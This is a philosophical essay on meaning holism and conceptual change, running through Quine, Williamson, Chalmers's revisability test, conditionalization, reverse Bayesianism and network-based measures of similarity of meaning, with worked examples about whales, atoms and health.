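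Quine thought that anyone who seems to reject the simplest laws of logic must be using "and" or "all" in an unfamiliar sense. Boghossian (1994), in *Inferential Role Semantics and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction*, finds obviousness as another possible criterion in Quine's explanation. The laws are so obvious that a bad translation is always a better explanation than a real denial. By that standard, though, "there have been black dogs" would belong to the core of "dog". Quine himself objected to implicit definition on the grounds that nobody could tell a sentence that defines a word from one that is merely obvious.

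### Competent speakers who refuse the inference

Timothy Williamson has a different objection to the idea of a core. In *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007), he argues that a person can understand any sentence without accepting it, even "every vixen is a vixen". One of his imaginary speakers, Peter, thinks that "every F is a G" implies that there is at least one F. Peter also believes that there are no vixens, so he doesn't accept that every vixen is a vixen. Another, Stephen, doesn't accept it because he thinks that sentences containing vague words can lack a truth value, and that this is one of them. Both men are philosophers who publish on the logic of "every". They use the word as other people do and mean to be speaking ordinary English, so it would be strange to tell them that they don't understand the word.

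The logician Vann McGee has rejected *modus ponens*, the rule that takes one from "if A then B" and A to B. *Is anything knowable on the basis of understanding alone?* (2011) reproduces Williamson's account of his proposed counterexample. Before the 1980 American election, polls put the Republican Ronald Reagan well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, with another Republican, John Anderson, a distant third. People had good reason to believe that if a Republican won, then if it wasn't Reagan it would be Anderson. They also had good reason to believe that a Republican would win. But they had no reason to believe that if it wasn't Reagan it would be Anderson, because it would obviously have been Carter. McGee may be wrong that this breaks the rule, but nobody would conclude that he doesn't know what "if" means.

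The philosopher Paolo Casalegno made a similar argument, which also applies to "and". He imagined people who understand a logical word but cannot make the inference that supposedly fixes its meaning. Boghossian answered both critics in *Inferentialism and the Epistemology of Logic* (2012). In a reply the same year, Williamson defended the examples and stressed that people also use logical words outside inference. A waiter who looks at a table and reports that a cup is chipped and a saucer is missing uses "and" competently without making any inference.

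In Tyler Burge's best-known example, a patient tells his doctor that he has arthritis in his thigh. Arthritis affects only the joints, so the patient rejects what looks like part of the word's definition. Burge still says that the patient has a false belief about arthritis, not a true belief about some other ailment he calls "arthritis", so the doctor can correct him. Burge thinks the patient understands the concept incompletely. Williamson goes further and says that someone who rejects an apparent part of a word's definition may understand the word as fully as anyone else does.

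Wikforss, in *Are There Understanding-Assent Links?*, accepts Williamson's examples but not everything he concludes from them. She points out that he gives each of his odd speakers a background story. If someone denied that vixens are female foxes and could give no reason, few people would say he understood the words. Burge himself allows that a man who claims to drink orangutans for breakfast probably means orange juice, though if he worked in a zoo, or a quack had sold him an expensive tonic, he might really mean orangutans. Wikforss concludes that understanding a word requires no particular belief, but it does require enough reasonable beliefs to make sense of the unusual ones.

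This gives up the core as a test that every competent speaker must pass. Meanings can still be stable, because on Wikforss's view many different patterns of belief can determine the same meaning. But Wikforss still needs to explain which patterns determine the same meaning. She suggests that the explanation will involve charity, the principle of interpreting people so that their beliefs come out reasonable. Charity deals well enough with the orangutan case, but it helps less with the woman's "health", since her beliefs at twenty were reasonable whichever way one interprets the word.

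### Splitting the atom

The examples so far concern individuals who disagree with everyone else, but in science a whole community can give up what looked like a definition. "Atom" comes from a Greek word for "uncuttable". John Dalton, who in 1808 used atoms to explain why elements combine in fixed proportions, wrote that people might as well try to add a planet to the solar system as create or destroy a particle of hydrogen. In 1897 J. J. Thomson showed that atoms contain something smaller, the electron, and in 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton used a machine to split atomic nuclei. Physicists kept the word "atom". If the step from "atom" to "indivisible" was in the concept's core, they began using the word for a different concept. If it wasn't, they discovered that atoms have parts, which is how most people would describe it.

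The criteria lead to different conclusions about "atom". A Victorian pupil may well have learned the word as meaning the smallest particle that nobody can divide, and so needed the idea of dividing first, whereas a pupil today learns about nuclei and electrons. Judged by the order of learning, the core has changed. By Horwich's criterion, the core is whatever explains most of a word's use. For Dalton, that was the idea that atoms of different elements have different weights and combine in simple ratios. He needed only to assume that chemical reactions don't break atoms up, which is still true of their nuclei. For the ancient atomists, who wanted to know whether matter can be divided for ever, indivisibility explained nearly everything else they said about atoms. So Horwich could say that the meaning changed between Democritus and Dalton, but not between Dalton and Thomson.

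That history is plausible, though it may partly reflect hindsight. A chemist asked in 1850 what an atom was might have mentioned indivisibility first. It is easy to call indivisibility inessential to chemistry now that chemistry has continued without it.

Suppose chemists defined "atom" implicitly, by adopting a theory and letting the word refer to whatever makes the theory true. If the theory included the claim that atoms are indivisible, nothing makes it true, so Dalton's "atom" referred to nothing. A more cautious definition would require only that atoms fit the theory if anything does. Thomson could have kept accepting that conditional, but he would then have had to conclude that there are no atoms, which no physicist did. On Devitt's view, "atom" kept its meaning if it kept the same way of referring to the same things. Whether words do that when a theory is rejected is a separate question.

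Boghossian recounts how geometry raised the same difficulty earlier. Non-Euclidean geometers denied things about distance that everyone had thought self-evident. If they meant the same by "distance" as Euclid's followers did, people had been misled for centuries by their supposed ability to see such truths directly. If each geometry gives "distance" its own meaning, nobody was misled, but the non-Euclidean geometers weren't disagreeing with Euclid's followers. The doctrine of implicit definition grew out of this episode, so unsurprisingly it tends to imply that a new theory is about a new subject.

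A change in a concept's core connections needn't make earlier beliefs unintelligible. In *How to Use a Concept You Reject*, McCullagh argues that using a concept to describe the world can have different requirements from using it to report what somebody thinks. A physicist who would never describe anything as an indivisible atom can still report that Dalton believed in indivisible atoms.

### Squirrels, koalas and medical databases

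Computer scientists face a practical version of the problem with what they call ontologies, which are files of terms and statements that let different databases share a vocabulary. Medical ontologies build on one another, so one for heart disease takes its term "disease" from a more general one. If holism were true of them, adding a single heart condition would change the meaning of "disease", and with it the meaning of every term in every connected file. In *Meaning Holism and Indeterminacy of Reference in Ontologies*, Barton, Fabry and Ethier (2024) worked out how far a change would spread under different accounts of meaning.

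They first consider identifying a term's meaning with its formal definition. But many terms have no formal definition, and some definitions are circular. If a chair is defined as whatever has a chair function, and a chair function as a function that only chairs have, the definitions fit tables and table functions equally well.

A broader account counts every statement that gives a necessary or a sufficient condition for the term, including statements that follow logically from others. Being an animal is a necessary condition for being a squirrel, and being a black squirrel is a sufficient one. A narrower account counts only nontrivial necessary conditions. Suppose a file initially contains only the statement that squirrels are animals. The table shows whether adding another statement changes the meaning of "squirrel".

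| Statement added | Holism | Necessary and sufficient conditions | Necessary conditions only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Koalas are animals | yes | no | no |
| Black squirrels are squirrels | yes | yes | no |
| No squirrel is a building | yes | yes | yes |

Barton and colleagues conclude that meanings depend on one another less than philosophers usually suppose. They still think the broader account would make building interconnected ontologies practically impossible, because every new kind of disease would change the meaning of "disease", which generally wouldn't happen on the narrower account.

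The "no" for koalas in the middle column is open to dispute. On the broader account, adding koalas changes the meaning of "animal", since being a koala is now sufficient for being an animal. Barton and colleagues count "squirrel" as unchanged because the list of conditions on squirrels keeps the same wording, but a holist would reply that the list contains the word "animal", which now means something else. This objection doesn't arise on the narrower account, because adding koalas puts no new condition on being an animal. "Animal" therefore keeps its meaning, and there is no change to pass on to "squirrel". By the same reasoning, the sailor's *mammal* could keep its meaning when he added whales to the mammals.

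Changes still spread on the narrower account, but mostly from general terms to more specific ones. If someone adds a condition on vertebrates to a file, this may change the meaning of every term for a kind of vertebrate. This resembles Dummett's picture, in which words depend on the words that come before them. One exception is a statement that squirrels are not buildings, which puts a condition on both terms and so changes "building" as well. Barton and colleagues therefore advise people who want to change a published term to introduce a new one or consult its author.

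People who build an ontology can decide which of its statements are analytic. They might define a term as "vertebrate with a heart" and record, as a discovery, that exactly the same animals have kidneys, or they might do the reverse. Ordinary thinkers don't label their own beliefs this way. For those who reject the distinction between analytic and other statements, Barton and colleagues suggest counting all the statements in the file, which leaves the results in the table unchanged. But a file of strict rules about classes omits most of what people believe about squirrels, such as that they are common in parks.

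They also discuss Putnam's fantasy that cats turn out to be robots sent by Martians. An ontology can identify a term by a code and attach the word "cat" as a label. If the code stands for an animal that meows, the ontology's editors can keep its definition, note that nothing on Earth satisfies it, and move the label to a new code for a robot that meows. Atoms could be handled the same way, with one code for Dalton's indivisible particles, which would have nothing under it, and another for the things physicists split, which would take the old label. This keeps the records tidy, but it assumes that physicists began talking about something different from what Dalton meant by "atom".

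### Which concepts have a core

The case for a core is strongest for logical words. Without the usual inferences, it is hard to say what would make a word mean *and*, and even Fodor explains such words by their roles. Williamson's examples show that one shouldn't use the core to test whether an individual speaker understands a word, but not that a community could drop all the usual inferences and still mean *and*.

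Words with a single criterion also keep their meaning when theories change. Putnam's examples include "bachelor", "widow" and "paediatrician". Essentially the only way to tell whether a woman is a widow is to find out whether her husband has died. No discovery about widows could outweigh this test, because there is no other test to set against it. A fortnight will still be fourteen days whatever physicists learn about time. An eccentric may dispute even these criteria, but that doesn't change what the words mean for everyone else.

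Natural-kind words and theoretical terms usually have several criteria. Chemists could recognise atoms by their weights and by the way they combined, so they could still identify atoms after atoms turned out to be divisible. At a given time, such a word may have a core in Horwich's sense, a pattern of use that explains the rest of its use. But later theories could revise any part of its meaning, except perhaps its connection to the things it refers to.

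In *Postscript*, twenty years after his original defence, Boghossian still finds role-based meaning plausible for logical words, and perhaps for theoretical terms, but not for colour words. A person could have the concept *red* without the concept *green*, so knowing that nothing is red and green all over can't be part of having either concept. He also excludes moral concepts, which raise a separate difficulty.

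"Health" is more like "atom" than like "widow". People judge health by strength, sleep, appetite, test results and how long their relatives lived. At twenty the woman counted being thin as one sign among several, and over the years the others outweighed it. That is some reason to think she kept her concept and learned more about what falls under it. But if she goes on correcting each sign using the others, she may eventually replace every sign she started with, one at a time.

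## Can learning be told apart from a change of meaning?

A woman who learns that there are four elephants in the Seattle Zoo doesn't seem to have changed what she means by "elephant". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example to show how hard it is to believe that every change of belief is a change of meaning. Molecularists avoid that conclusion by tying meaning to a core of connections, but nobody has found a convincing core for words such as "whale" and "health". Another approach keeps all the connections and measures them with probabilities, so that a connection can include what a thinker would conclude if she learned something she doesn't yet know.

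### Field's definition

Field's 1977 definition, which Fodor and Lepore tested with the brown cows, takes this approach. It uses a person's credences, her degrees of confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Her conditional credence in a sentence S given another sentence T, written P(S | T), is how confident she would be of S supposing that T is true. The role of S is the function that takes each other sentence T to P(S | T). In Fodor and Lepore's example, the role of "it is raining" includes her credence in rain supposing that the streets are wet, that the sun is out, and even that elephants have wings.

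The definition can distinguish between sentences that a person believes equally strongly. A sky-watcher might have a credence of 0.8 in both "the Morning Star is a planet" and "the Evening Star is a planet". But if he supposes that the Evening Star twinkles like the fixed stars, only his credence in the second sentence drops.

Comparing two people is harder. Before we can compare a sailor's credences with a zoologist's, we must know which of the zoologist's sentences corresponds to the sailor's "it has lungs". Matching sentences by sound isn't enough, since Bruce and Walter both said "grug" and meant different drinks. Even with the sentences matched, two people with different evidence would hardly ever have all the same credences. The definition works best within one person, which fits Field's doubt that "same content" refers to the same relation within one person as between people.

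A single person at two times is an intermediate case. He has mostly the same sentences at both times, but learning something changes some of his credences, so by Field's definition the roles change too. Other credences stay the same, and they may be the ones that matter for meaning.

### The whale in numbers

Suppose the sailor, before he reads any zoology, wonders what an animal off the bow is. His credence that it is a fish, given that it is a whale, is 0.9. He thinks it unlikely but not impossible that whales have lungs and feed their young on milk, as the book will tell him. We can picture his credences by dividing the possibility that the animal is a whale into 1,000 equally likely cases.

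| | Whales have lungs and milk | They don't | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The animal is a fish | 5 | 895 | 900 |
| The animal is not a fish | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The animal is a fish in 900 of the 1,000 cases, which gives the 0.9. But whales have lungs and milk in 100 of the cases, and the animal is a fish in only five of those. So his credence that it is a fish, given that it is a whale *and* that whales have lungs and milk, is 0.05. He has this credence before he opens the book, perhaps because he has never heard of a fish that gives milk.

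He then reads the book and believes it, which rules out the 900 cases without lungs and milk. The animal is a fish in five of the remaining 100.

| His credence that the animal is a fish, given that | Before reading | After reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| it is a whale | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| it is a whale, and whales have lungs and milk | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The sailor has followed a rule called conditionalization. If E is everything a person learns between two times, her new credence in any sentence S should equal her old credence in S given E, or P_new(S) = P_old(S | E).

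Once he is certain about the lungs and milk, no cases remain in which the book is wrong, so the table no longer gives a credence for them. If the book instead leaves him only 99 per cent sure, his credence that a whale is a fish falls to about 0.06. His credence that it is a fish if the book is right remains 0.05, and his credence that it is a fish if the book is wrong remains 895 in 900, or about 0.994.

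Reading the book changed the roles of "whale" and "fish" if a concept's role consists of the thinker's present credences, but not if it consists of the way his credences respond to evidence. The second definition casts doubt on the step in the argument for holism that seemed hardest to deny, that a change of belief changes the inferences involving a concept. The sailor was prepared to infer "not a fish" from lungs and milk before he learned that whales have them.

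The second definition also helps with a puzzle about reasoning that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. If every new belief changes what a thinker's words mean, then her words change meaning whenever she draws a new conclusion, so she can't validly infer anything new. But if meanings depend on how she responds to evidence, her words can mean the same thing in the premises and the conclusion.

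### Chalmers's test

Chalmers (2011), in *Revisability and Conceptual Change in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism"*, uses conditionalization to answer Quine. Quine claimed that people can hold any statement true whatever happens, if they adjust enough of their other beliefs, and that no statement is immune to revision. Grice and Strawson (1956) replied that someone who gives up a statement may be admitting that it is false or may have started using its words differently. If "bachelor" came to mean a sociable man, everyone would give up "all bachelors are unmarried", but the sentence would be no less analytic in its old sense. Quine could still ask for a principled way to tell these two cases apart.

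Chalmers gives the example of Fred, who asserts that all bachelors are untidy. When Fred is shown a tidy unmarried man of 25, he says the man isn't a bachelor, because bachelors must be over 30. When he is shown a man of 35 with a spotless apartment, he points to the mess in the man's sock drawer. Fred can keep defending his claim in these ways indefinitely.

Chalmers tests whether Fred's concept has changed by asking what Fred thought before he met the man of 25. If Fred already had a high credence that all bachelors are untidy, on the supposition that there are tidy unmarried men of 25, then he had an unusual concept of a bachelor all along, and Chalmers calls his later judgement "prefigured". If that conditional credence was low, Fred should have given up his sentence but didn't, and Chalmers calls the judgement "postfigured". Chalmers argues that a postfigured judgement means either that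 Fred wasn't fully rational or that the content of his sentence changed. The first explanation doesn't help Quine, because everyone agrees that an irrational person can hold on to any sentence.

By this test, the sailor kept his concepts, because his conditional credence of 0.05 already fit his later rejection of "whales are fish". He may once have said that whales are fish by definition, but he was wrong about his own concept, given that low credence. Chalmers treats Putnam's robot cats the same way in *Constructing the World, Chapter 7*. If people would already say that cats are not animals, supposing the story is true, then "all cats are animals" wasn't analytic to begin with.

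Suppose a shipmate starts with the same credences as the sailor, reads the same book and believes it, but still calls whales fish with a credence of 0.9. His old credences committed him to 0.05. If he isn't being irrational, he has changed a concept, and perhaps he now uses "fish" to mean anything with fins that lives in the sea. A second shipmate would have said before reading the book that a whale with lungs and milk was still a fish, because it had fins and lived in the sea, and his credence in this was already 0.9. He learned the same facts and kept his concept, which was never the same as the sailor's. The two shipmates talk in exactly the same way after reading the book, and differ only in what they would have said before.

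The test shows that something changed for the first shipmate, but not which word changed its meaning. He might have kept his concept of a fish and begun to use "whale" for some very large fish.

For the woman's concept of health, the test depends on what she would have said at twenty about cases she came across later. Suppose someone had asked her then to imagine that thin people who sleep badly die sooner than heavier people who sleep well. If she would have called the heavier people healthier, her later opinion is at least partly something she learned about health. If she would have called the thin people still healthier, though unlucky, her concept probably changed.

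### What the test gets wrong

People often have no relevant conditional credence. The sailor, for example, may never have wondered whether whales give milk. Chalmers's method descends from one that Rudolf Carnap proposed in 1955 for finding out what a German speaker means by "Pferd", which was to describe all sorts of possible cases to him and ask whether he would apply the word. Since people make mistakes, such as thinking that 36 + 27 = 73, Chalmers instead asks what the speaker would say if he reasoned ideally. This works well for sums, but it is less clear what the sailor would conclude about whales if he reasoned ideally, because two sensible sailors could give different weights to fins and milk.

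A person can also decide that her old conditional credences were poor. A doctor might realise that for years she has given too much weight to one symptom, and change her mind about what it indicates without new evidence and presumably without a new concept of the disease. Chalmers could say that she hadn't thought things through and so wasn't fully rational. But then few people are ever fully rational in his sense, and for everyone else a departure from earlier credences doesn't prove that a concept has changed.

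The test also assumes that the words describing the evidence keep their meanings. Facts about lungs and milk can't show whether "fish" has changed its meaning if "lungs" and "milk" may have changed theirs too, and a holist will say they have. But the sailor could apply the test to all his sentences together. If every new credence equals the old one conditional on what he read, his whole pattern of belief has changed only in the way he was already disposed to change it. To maintain that the sailor's meanings changed, a holist would then have to define roles by his present credences.

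Heck argues in *Chalmers on Analyticity and A Priority* that the test can also miss a real change of meaning. A speaker might discover that most people use "bachelor" for a man who isn't in a sexually exclusive relationship, married or not, and that dictionaries define it that way. It would then be rational to stop accepting the sentence "all bachelors are unmarried". Most people would already agree that this is rational if asked to suppose that they had made the discovery. The rejection is therefore prefigured, so by Chalmers's test the word has kept its meaning, although the speaker has plainly adopted a new one.

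Chalmers could exclude evidence about how other people use words. Heck replies that this would require knowing in advance which facts fix meaning, and the test was supposed to make that unnecessary. Such cases don't have to be far-fetched. For years Heck couldn't remember whether "Hesperus" or "Phosphorus" was the name for the evening star.

This objection also affects the whale example, because the sailor learns from a zoology book both that whales have lungs and how zoologists use the word "fish". If he stops calling whales fish because they produce milk, he has learned something about whales, but if he stops because educated people don't talk that way, he may have learned only something about a word. Chalmers allows for what he calls deferential concepts, such as that of a patient who means by "arthritis" whatever doctors mean by it. A sailor with a deferential concept of fish could follow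 the zoologists without changing his concept, even if they later changed theirs.

The test works better against Quine's first claim than against his second. A person could hold every statement true whatever happened, without irrationality or a change of concept, only if her credence in every statement stayed high on any evidence, which it obviously would not. The second claim requires only that, for every statement, her credence in it would be low on some possible evidence. Chalmers sees no good reason to believe this, but Heck thinks evidence about usage provides one. *Quinean Updates* defends Quine by arguing that both claims, properly understood, are largely consistent with conditionalization.

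### Possibilities nobody had thought of

Chalmers's test compares a person's new credence with her old conditional credence, which she can have only if she could already entertain the supposition. Dalton could have considered what would follow if two atoms of hydrogen differed in weight. But he had no credence that atoms are indivisible given that they contain electrons, because he had no concept of an electron. He could have given some credence to "something I haven't thought of", but he couldn't have said what experimental results to expect if that were true. When Thomson's results came in, a chemist trained on Dalton's theory had no earlier conditional credence to follow or depart from, and the same is true in some of the most important changes of theory.

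In *Reverse Bayesianism*, the economists Karni and Vierø (2010) worked out how a person's credences might change in such cases. Conditionalization only removes possibilities, as the sailor removed 900 of his 1,000 cases, and they wanted a model that could also add them. They define a possible state by what each available act would lead to. With two acts and two outcomes, there are four states. If the person discovers a third outcome, there are nine, because either act might lead to any of the three. If she discovers a third act instead, there are eight, because each of the original four states splits into two.

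Columbus's voyage is one of their examples of a new outcome. He presumably considered reaching India, turning back and sinking, but he couldn't have considered discovering a new continent. The first artificial nuclear chain reaction was a new act. People already knew about electricity and explosions, and physicists had found a new way to produce them.

People sometimes give zero credence to a possibility they can conceive of. When the French were trying to build the Panama Canal, doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants out, and the mosquitoes that carry yellow fever bred in the bowls. The doctors could have understood the claim that their bowls were spreading the fever, but it didn't occur to them that it might be true. If their credence in it was zero, conditionalization could never have raised it.

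Karni and Vierø's rule for all these cases is to keep the ratios between the old credences. Suppose the sailor sees an unfamiliar animal in a river mouth and has a credence of 0.6 that it is a fish and 0.4 that it is a seal. Then it occurs to him that it might be another kind of sea mammal, one that grazes underwater like a cow. If he gives this a credence of 0.5, the others shrink to 0.3 and 0.2, still in the ratio of three to two. If he later rules out the sea cow, ordinary conditionalization returns them to 0.6 and 0.4. Karni and Vierø call their rule "reverse Bayesianism" because it is conditionalization run backwards.

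They derive the rule from assumptions about a person's choices. The main one is that discovering a new possibility doesn't change her preferences between two acts that differ only in what they lead to in the old states. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) later generalised the result to discoveries that also rule out some old possibilities, as new theories usually do.

The rule doesn't determine how much credence the sailor should give the sea cow, so it allows 0.01 as well as 0.99. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't determine starting credences either. That is a fair defence of a theory of choice, but the gap limits how much the rule can help with Chalmers's test. Whatever credence the sailor gives the sea cow, it can't show that he has changed a concept. At most, a change in the ratio between his credences in "fish" and "seal" could show that.

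Anna Mahtani objects even to keeping the ratios, because the rule can give contradictory instructions depending on which sentences one applies it to. Before the sailor thought of sea cows, seals were the only sea mammals he knew of, so he gave "it is a mammal" the same credence as "it is a seal", 0.4. The rule seems to require him to keep the ratios of "fish" to "seal" and of "fish" to "mammal". He can't keep both if he gives "it is a sea cow" any credence, because a sea cow is a mammal and not a seal.

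Karni and Vierø's own rule avoids the contradiction because it applies to states, and "mammal" now covers a state that wasn't there before. But someone still has to decide which possibility on the new list is the old one. For the sailor, being a seal and being a sea mammal used to be the same possibility, and now they are two. Deciding which one he was thinking of before requires knowing what his old thought meant.

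Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson object that a new possibility can give someone a reason to change the old ratios. In one of their examples, a man wonders whether the film at his local cinema is a thriller or a comedy. He then realises that the dialogue might be easy or difficult to follow. He thinks the owner prefers films with easy dialogue, and he associates easy dialogue with thrillers, so he becomes more confident that the film is a thriller. This seems reasonable, and his concepts of a thriller and a comedy haven't changed. So a change in the ratios isn't a reliable sign of a change in meaning either. A defender of the rule could restrict it to new possibilities that have no bearing on the old ones, but a new scientific theory nearly always bears on the old theories.

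Karni and Vierø's model also includes preferences, which it assumes are stable. If a person prefers one lottery to another, and both involve only the old outcomes, she still prefers it after discovering a new outcome. If Columbus preferred reaching India to turning back, he would still prefer it after hearing of America. Karni and Vierø (2014) extend the approach to people who expect to discover outcomes they can't yet imagine, and who give these outcomes some value in advance.

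The assumption is plausible for outcomes such as losing a ship, which are easy to recognise before and after a discovery. It is harder to apply to the woman's resolution. We could say that her preference for being healthy had stayed the same only if being healthy as she understood it at twenty and being healthy as she understands it at fifty counted as the same outcome.

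## Can meanings be similar when none are identical?

The woman may not mean exactly the same thing by "health" at fifty as she did at twenty, but her later meaning is much closer to her earlier one than to anything she ever meant by "wealth" or "fame". Many holists accept the instability thesis, that any change of belief changes the meanings of the concepts involved, but add that the changes are nearly always tiny. They think similar meanings are enough for people to keep resolutions, change their minds and disagree with their doctors. Harman, Block and Brandom have all given versions of this reply.

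A holist then has to explain what makes two meanings similar, and the natural explanation is shared beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a husband and wife who both believe that cats make good pets, that cats are mammals and that cats are usually smaller than dogs. These shared beliefs seem to show that they mean nearly the same by "cat", but they share the beliefs only if they mean the same by "pet", "mammal" and "dog", and according to holism they don't. Fodor and Lepore have pressed this objection since their 1992 book.

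For some words, people share few beliefs, however one counts them. Someone who has never been to Omaha may know only that it is a city in Nebraska, while someone who grew up there knows thousands of things about it.

### Larry, Moe and the birds

In *How to be a meaning holist* (1996), Eric Lormand tried to find meanings that stay exactly the same. He divided a concept's connections into "units", each roughly a separate test for applying the concept, and counted every unit as one of the concept's meanings. In his example, a boy called Larry has three units for *bird*: a feathered flying animal, a thing that mommy calls "a bird", and a thing similar enough to certain birds he has seen. His brother Moe, who may be blind, has only the second. Since the boys share that unit, they can agree that Tweetie is a bird in that sense. If Larry later changes one of his units, he still has the other two.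 Lormand concluded that meanings could be stable even if the most extreme holism were true.

Margolis and Laurence (1998), in *Multiple Meanings and the Stability of Content*, reply that the units are made of concepts too. If Larry learns something new about feathers, the change spreads from *feather* to *bird*, *animal*, *human* and *mommy*, and so to the unit he shared with Moe. Each concept then has several unstable meanings instead of one.

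Margolis and Laurence also deny that sharing units is the same as sharing a meaning. Larry might wrongly believe that birds croak and that a girl called Susie is afraid of them, while Moe believes both things about frogs. Larry's *bird* could then share more units with Moe's *frog* than with Moe's *bird*.

Lormand allows that some units might consist entirely of basic concepts, which don't depend on the rest of the system, and that one could add a concept's reference to its list of meanings. Margolis and Laurence answer that all the stability would then come from the part of the theory that isn't holistic. This defeats Lormand's claim about extreme holism, but a two-factor theorist such as Block can accept their point. For Block, the husband and wife can share the belief that cats make good pets if the same facts would make it true for both of them, even if they think of pets slightly differently.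 Most of their beliefs about cats match in this way, so their words for cats are similar in meaning, but this similarity depends on the words having the same reference.

### Diamonds and zircons

Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, argue that similarity of meaning couldn't replace identity of meaning even if someone managed to define it. If "is dead" expressed only something similar to being dead, it might express being comatose on one's deathbed, and "Nixon is dead" could then be true while Nixon was alive. Explanations of what people do would fail too. If a woman wants a diamond and believes she can get one only at a certain shop, she will go there. If she believes instead that the shop sells zircons, she may well stay at home, although manufacturers make zircons to resemble diamonds. Minds are largely for telling similar things apart, such as a landscape with a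 tiger in it and a similar-looking one without.

These examples depend on the holist giving up sameness of meaning everywhere, which isn't necessary. At any one moment, the woman's *diamond* has a single role, and therefore a single meaning, in both her desire and her belief. The holist needs similarity only to compare different people, or one person at different times. The objection is more troubling in those cases. If someone resolves at twenty to have a diamond and at fifty is satisfied with a zircon, the similarity between the two is little comfort.

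Unlike identity, similarity also doesn't carry over from step to step. A cat is like a leopard, because both are felines, and a leopard is like an explosion, because both are dangerous, but a cat isn't much like an explosion. A concept that changes only slightly each year may therefore end up quite unlike the original.

In that example, the respect in which things are similar changes halfway through. The philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out that any two things are similar in some respect. *Health* and *teapot*, for example, are both concepts that most people acquire before leaving school. So a holist must say which respects matter for meaning, and Fodor and Lepore suspect that this is as hard as saying which inferences fix meaning.

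### Churchland's space of faces

Paul Churchland, a philosopher who draws heavily on neuroscience, proposed that similarity of meaning is closeness in a space. He illustrated the idea with face perception. A simple version of the space has three dimensions, one of which might be the width of the nose. Each face has a position in the space, and faces with nearby positions look alike. Churchland thought that a realistic space for faces would have at least twenty dimensions, and that other concepts also have positions in spaces that a brain or an artificial neural network has learned. Townsend (2023) explains in *Representation in Neural Networks* that, on Churchland's view, once a network has learned a task, the relations among its internal states correspond to relations among the things the task is about.

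Fodor and Lepore object that whether closeness in the space reflects similarity depends on the choice of dimensions. If the weight of the face's owner replaces the width of the nose, faces that are close together in the space no longer look alike. It is also unclear whether apples belong in a space of colours, because typical apples are red, or red belongs in a space of fruits, because a typical red is the red of an apple.

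The dimensions also need meanings of their own. If *redness* gets its meaning from its position in some further space, the dimensions of that space need meanings too, and so on without end. *Redness* might instead get its meaning from a causal relation to red things, but then Fodor and Lepore ask why *dog* shouldn't get its meaning from a causal relation to dogs, as Fodor's own theory holds.

Another problem is that two people's conceptual spaces may not have the same dimensions. One person may think that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, while the other has never heard of Guadalajara. The first person's concept of Nebraska then has a position on a dimension that the second person's space lacks. Distance within a space can't measure how similar their concepts are, because the concepts are in different spaces.

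### Comparing distances

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, answered that one can ignore the dimensions. They proposed that two systems represent a set of things in the same way if the distances among the points in one system match those among the corresponding points in the other. They tested the idea on small artificial neural networks, which pass numbers from input units through a middle layer of "hidden" units to output units. Each input activates every hidden unit to some degree, and these degrees are the coordinates of a point, so a network with three hidden units has a three-dimensional space.

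Three points can illustrate the method. Suppose a network with two hidden units represents a zoologist. It puts a whale at (0, 0), a seal at (3, 0) and a cod at (0, 4). A network with three hidden units represents the sailor. Before he reads any zoology, it puts the whale at (1, 1, 1), the seal at (1, 5, 1) and the cod at (4, 1, 1). Afterwards the whale stays at (1, 1, 1), but the seal moves to (7, 1, 1) and the cod to (1, 9, 1). We can't compare the coordinates directly, because one network has two for each animal and the other has three, but each network gives three distances between the animals.

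| Distance between | Zoologist | Sailor before reading | Sailor after reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| whale and seal | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| whale and cod | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| seal and cod | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The next step is to calculate the correlation between the two lists of distances, which is 1 if they rise and fall exactly together and 0 if they show no such pattern. Subtracting the average from each distance leaves −1, 0 and 1 for the zoologist, and 0, −1 and 1 for the sailor before he reads. Multiplying these in pairs and adding the products gives 0 + 0 + 1 = 1. Each list has a length of √2 (the square root of the sum of its squares), so dividing by √2 × √2 gives a correlation of 0.5. After he reads, the sailor's numbers are −2, 0 and 2, and the correlation is 1. All his distances are now twice the zoologist's, but overall scale doesn't affect the correlation. Shifting, rotating or reflecting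 the whole space would not change the distances.

Laakso and Cottrell trained networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They coded the light from the samples in several ways, which they likened to the sense organs of different species. Each network yields 196,251 distances, one for each pair of samples. When networks used the same coding but started from different random settings, the correlations between their distances were above 0.87. Across three of the codings, the correlations were above 0.8. In a second experiment, networks with the same coding but different numbers of hidden units, from three to ten, had an average correlation of 0.934.

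The agreement between "species" is less impressive than it sounds, because the three codings were already alike. Before any training, two of them correlated almost perfectly, and the third correlated with each of those at about 0.6. A fourth coding numbered the samples in order. In the second experiment, networks using a version of it correlated at only about 0.3 with networks using one of the others, which Laakso and Cottrell attributed mainly to shorter training. So two networks can learn to sort the same samples under the same five labels and still arrange them quite differently. Townsend later extended the method and found consistent arrangements in networks that sorted colours, but face-recognition networks could differ in their arrangements.

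Fodor and Lepore reply that a dimension in one of these networks is a unit, not a property such as redness, and that similar patterns of activity needn't have similar meanings. This is correct, but Laakso and Cottrell assume Churchland's theory that distances capture meaning. They aim to show that if the theory is true, one can compare the meanings in two different systems.

Fodor and Lepore also attack Churchland's own suggestion, which was to look for the smaller of two spaces inside the larger one. Suppose one person locates rocks by hardness, colour and weight. Another adds a dimension for animacy, and believes that rocks are more animate than turtles. Rocks have the same position on the three shared dimensions, but the two people's concepts of a rock are hardly similar. Laakso and Cottrell's method works better here, because the second person's rocks are in a different place relative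 to turtles and other animals, which would lower the correlation between the two lists of distances.

A harder problem is deciding which point in one system corresponds to which in the other. Laakso and Cottrell label each point with the colour sample that produced it, so the points are matched by their relation to the world. The distances only measure how similar the arrangements are once the points are matched. There is no comparable sample of health or democracy, and matching points by words instead would bring back the problem of "grug".

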